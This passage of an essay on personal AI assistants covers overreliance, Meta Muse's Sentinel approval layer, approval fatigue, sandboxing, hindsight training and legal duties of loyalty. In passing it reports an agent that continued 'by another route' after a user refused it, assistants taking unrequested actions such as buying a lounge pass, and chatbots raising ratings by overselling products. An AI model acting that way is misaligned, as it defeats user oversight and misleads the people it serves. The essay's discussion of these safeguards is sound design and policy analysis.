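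Such limits make the assistant worse at some things people value. If Nora really is exhausted, a good friend would notice and say so. An assistant could ask whether she feels up to Thursday after four late meetings. That leaves the interpretation to her, although her reply will give the assistant another fact to store.

### Periods without suggestions

An assistant that sometimes stays silent gives its user some practice at deciding without it. It could stay silent for one day each week, or on a random share of everyday decisions, which would also give researchers the comparisons they need between decisions made with and without its help.

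*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, though it had a different aim. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One AI advised on every decision, while the other explained that it advised selectively and then stayed silent on some decisions, chosen at random. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they had been right.

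People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes stayed silent, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to relief from the tiring work of comparing every recommendation with one's own opinion. When the AI always spoke, the self-rated experts accepted less of its advice as the session went on, and occasional silence slowed that decline.

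This result is mixed for someone worried about overreliance. Silence may make the remaining suggestions more influential, which is good if they are as sound as the ones in the experiment. The researchers measured acceptance, so they couldn't show whether people thought harder during the silences. Someone who expects the assistant back tomorrow may also postpone the decision, as some participants in Liu and colleagues' study did when they waited for help to appear.

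A day of silence would also hide some useful warnings. The assistant should still alert the user to bills, possible fraud and calendar clashes, but stay quiet about matters such as whom to see and what to cook.

### How Muse asks for permission

Meta and OpenAI both rely heavily on approval, which comes between the assistant's suggestion and its effect. In Meta's Muse, the assistant never acts on the outside world directly. It proposes an action, such as sending an email, and a separate component called Sentinel determines what happens next. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart at the system level.

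Sentinel compares the action with the permissions the user has given. It then allows the action, blocks it, or refers it to the user, according to Axios. A user can let Muse read email but not send it, or limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Muse also keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do. Muse can't override Sentinel, SiliconANGLE reports. This separation is valuable because an assistant that has misunderstood its instructions, or been tricked by a web page, can't approve its own mistake.

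The weak point is the user. Suppose Nora received 100 approval requests a day and ought to refuse one of them. If reading each properly took 15 seconds, she would spend 25 minutes a day to catch one mistake. After a week of requests that were nearly all fine, approving them unread would seem reasonable and would take her less than two minutes a day.

Programmers who use AI agents already face too many approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, and shouldn't be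 taken as a sign of growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

Meta's executives told Axios they had this problem in mind. Muse asks the user about sensitive actions, such as purchases, and goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. If screening by risk cut Nora's 100 requests to the ten most serious, including the bad one, she could read them all in two and a half minutes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in May that screening by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both few requests and high security, and that no product yet used it, though Muse has since moved in that direction.

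Alternatively, the agent can work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off space that keeps it from damaging anything outside. According to the same paper, Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission requests in its coding tool, Claude Code, by 84%. A personal assistant can write drafts and do research in a sandbox, but it has to act outside the sandbox to send Sam a message.

Users could also write their own rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or reject every action, and another decided only on those that an AI reviewer referred to them.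 The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent, including setting rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| AI reviewer first | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

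The group that set its own rules did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant asked. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Setting rules may make people feel protected and look less closely, but the experiment can't show why. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison isn't fully random.

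This result doesn't fit the theory of approval fatigue well, since the people who received the most requests were the most careful. But the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and fatigue may take days to develop. The programmers' reports come from much heavier use.

Grading by risk depends on the software recognising risky actions, and Yan's classifier, tested separately, missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that the system stopped or asked about from 4% to 7%.

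Grading each action separately may also miss a danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the request may not contain the information a person needs to judge the action. Twenty emails politely refusing a friend would each count as low-risk. To catch the pattern, the system would have to grade the series, for example by noting that Nora has declined every invitation from Sam since August.

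Most importantly, approval comes too late to protect deliberation. If Muse had written Nora's refusal, Sentinel would have worked as intended by asking her whether to send it, and she would have tapped "send", as she did anyway. Sentinel can establish that she authorised the message, but it asks only after the assistant has noticed, interpreted and weighed the situation.

### Training on what people endorse later

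A company can also train the assistant on later endorsement instead of immediate approval. A suggestion then counts as good only if Nora is still glad of it after a week or a month, rather than as soon as she taps "send".

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers, collecting ratings only after simulating what happened when the shopper followed the advice. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings could raise its scores by making a product sound better than it was, but this no longer worked once the rater knew how the purchase turned out. In a study with real people, the chatbots trained on hindsight helped users reach their goals more often and earned higher satisfaction than those trained on immediate ratings, although the outcomes used in training were all simulated.

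Shopping suits the method because the buyer soon discovers whether the camera has the feature she wanted. Feedback on everyday suggestions is slower and scarcer. If Nora receives ten suggestions a day and answers one question a week about an old one, the company gets her verdict on about 1.4% of them. People who felt let down may have stopped using the assistant before anyone asks them. Nora also can't judge whether the dinner she missed would have been better than the evening she spent at home.

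The assistant may also have changed her by the time she gives her verdict, as with Nora after ten evenings of takeaway. Checking whether people later endorse the advice can identify advice they regret, but it fails when the advice has changed what they would regret. It would also miss false beliefs that last, as most of those in the Claude study did.

To reduce the problem, a company could ask Nora, before giving her an assistant, how she would want it to balance rest and time with friends. After six months, it could show her how often the assistant had suggested each and ask whether she approves. Training could then reward only what both answers support. This would prevent most steering, but it would also rule out help with changes that Nora comes to value only after making them, like the swimming lessons she at first resisted.

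### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the principles they want their models to follow, and both documents address dependence. In principle, these rules can affect every step of the cycle because they guide training as well as behaviour.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, uses a test close to later endorsement, under which reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude should just provide it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't good for her. Under the constitution, Claude should also encourage independent thinking, be wary of promoting its own views, and be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

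OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from steering users towards the model's own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. It also rules out flattery. In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle that agents should act within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. In October 2025 it added a section on real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

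These principles are sensible, but the model still has to make difficult judgments to apply either one. Nora's notification contained no flattery and arguably no agenda. It mentioned her late meetings but not that Sam had asked twice before, which could be selective emphasis or just brevity. "On reflection" is no easier to apply, because the assistant has to predict what Nora would conclude if she thought about it, and what she accepts is poor evidence of that. The rules also address emotional dependence more directly than practical dependence, in which someone stops planning her own week.

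Published principles give outsiders a standard to test an assistant's behavior against. But the company can rewrite them at any time, and a user who thinks her assistant has violated them usually has no remedy.

### Loyalty and manipulation in law

A legal duty of loyalty would provide a remedy. Doctors and lawyers know a lot about people who can't easily check their advice, so the law in many countries forbids them to exploit that position. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding sensitive personal data should owe similar duties, as "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog went further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), proposing that companies should not process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

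The proposal fits an always-present assistant better than a social network, because the assistant claims to act for one person. A duty of loyalty might forbid Meta to take its planned commission into account when it trains Muse to make suggestions. A regulator could check by comparing what Muse recommends to similar users with and without a commission at stake. A weaker version would let Meta consider the commission if it told the user, but people who approve suggestions in a few seconds probably won't read a disclosure.

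Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when users spend more, and a vague duty to users could make a business that depends on surveillance look respectable without changing it. The second objection seems weaker for a company funded by subscriptions. A court would also face the familiar problem of deciding whether to judge Nora's interests by her tastes before or after she used the assistant. A duty of loyalty is therefore most useful against plain conflicts of interest. It wouldn't require friction, because a perfectly loyal assistant might still do Nora's thinking for her if she let it.

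In the United States, a group of senators included a duty of loyalty in the Data Care Act of 2018, but the bill didn't become law. The European Union has taken a narrower approach. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

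The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers companies outside the EU that offer their systems there. It therefore applies to dots, which reached ordinary subscribers in the EU in December 2026, but not to Muse while Meta offers it only in the United States. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act but left this ban unchanged.

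Nora's notification would almost certainly be legal in the EU. Suggesting that she decline, with a true remark about her calendar, is hardly a manipulative technique, and a missed dinner isn't significant harm. The law would more likely apply to an assistant that invented a deadline to push a struggling user into an expensive loan. Gradual influence falls between these two cases. The Act's preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time, and the company need not have intended it. But somebody would still have to prove that a year of small suggestions amounted to a prohibited technique, and that the user would have decided differently without them.

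### Is friction paternalistic?

Adults are entitled to decide what deserves their attention. Someone with two jobs and three children may be delighted to have an assistant answer her invitations, and she might fairly resent a designer who makes her reflect on each one. If one company's assistant asks users what they think and another's handles the task without asking, many people will switch to the second, and the first company's caution won't protect them.

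The commercial worry has some support. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people found the designs with friction more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. Cheng and colleagues' participants also preferred responses that gave them a verdict. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make a similar point in *Position* about civic debate, where people may prefer validation to challenge. They argue that AI should make information easier to get but shouldn't try to speed up deliberation.

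However, the original design wasn't neutral either, because it made accepting harder for Nora than declining. Making the two equally easy takes nothing away from her and doesn't depend on any view about how much she should think.

Friction is also easier to defend when the user chooses it. Some people in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to hand over fewer judgments once they saw how often they did so. An assistant could show its users a similar summary and let them choose whether to add friction, which also respects those who are happy as they are. Yan's experiment suggests keeping the choice simple, because people who have to write general rules tend to postpone the decision.

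Some people who would benefit from friction will never turn it on. For them, mild friction by default seems justified, just as a bank may ask a customer to confirm an unusually large payment. A compulsory delay before every private and reversible decision would be much harder to justify, and it probably wouldn't work, given how quickly people found ways around Chen and Gero's word limit.

### The invitation again

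If an assistant can sort decisions, it can save its friction for the few that need it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list features of a task that should affect how much freedom an AI gets. These overlap with the features that make a handover worrying, and also include how serious a failure would be. They also want agents to supply "dynamic cognitive friction", which means stopping to question an ambiguous request even if it breaks no rule.

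Most of what Nora's assistant does would stay automatic under such a scheme. It would reorder coffee, move a dentist's appointment that clashes with a meeting, and chase a refund after one tap from her. It would also decline, if she had told it to, an invitation for a time when she is already booked. These tasks are easy to check, and her friendships don't depend on them.

When Sam's invitation arrives on Tuesday afternoon, the assistant would handle the same five decisions differently, because Nora is free on Thursday and the answer depends on what she wants.

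| Decision | Original assistant | Redesigned assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Interrupts her between meetings | Waits until the evening, since Sam doesn't need an answer before Wednesday |
| Interpreting | Concludes that she is tired | Lists the four late meetings and draws no conclusion |
| Weighing | Puts rest ahead of friendship | Adds that Sam has asked twice before, and recommends nothing |
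| Choosing | Offers a finished refusal | Offers "yes", "no" and "I'll tell you tomorrow" with equal prominence |
| Wording | Blames work and proposes no other date | Drafts the answer she picks and leaves the reason for her to write |

The assistant still does a lot for her. It remembers the invitation, finds the facts, checks the last train home and adds the dinner to her calendar if she accepts. If she asks for its opinion, it can give one, preferably after she has said which way she is leaning. If she declines, it records that, but doesn't record that she prefers quiet weeknights unless she says so.

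If three of Nora's 70 weekly suggestions are like this one and each takes two minutes, the new design would take six minutes of her week. The other 67 would be as quick as before. Someone who finds that too much could give the assistant a standing rule, like Nora's January rule about busy weeks. After three months, the assistant might ask them to review the rule and show them a list of the people it had turned down.

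The sorting will sometimes go wrong. Nora's assistant might treat a lunch invitation from a former colleague as routine and decline it because of a deadline, not knowing that his wife has just died. Wheeler and colleagues found that only 3.3% of people's descriptions of how an AI should do a task included requests for sources, reasons or confirmation, so few users are likely to look for such mistakes. A short weekly list of the personal messages the assistant answered on its own would let Nora notice this mistake in time to ring him.
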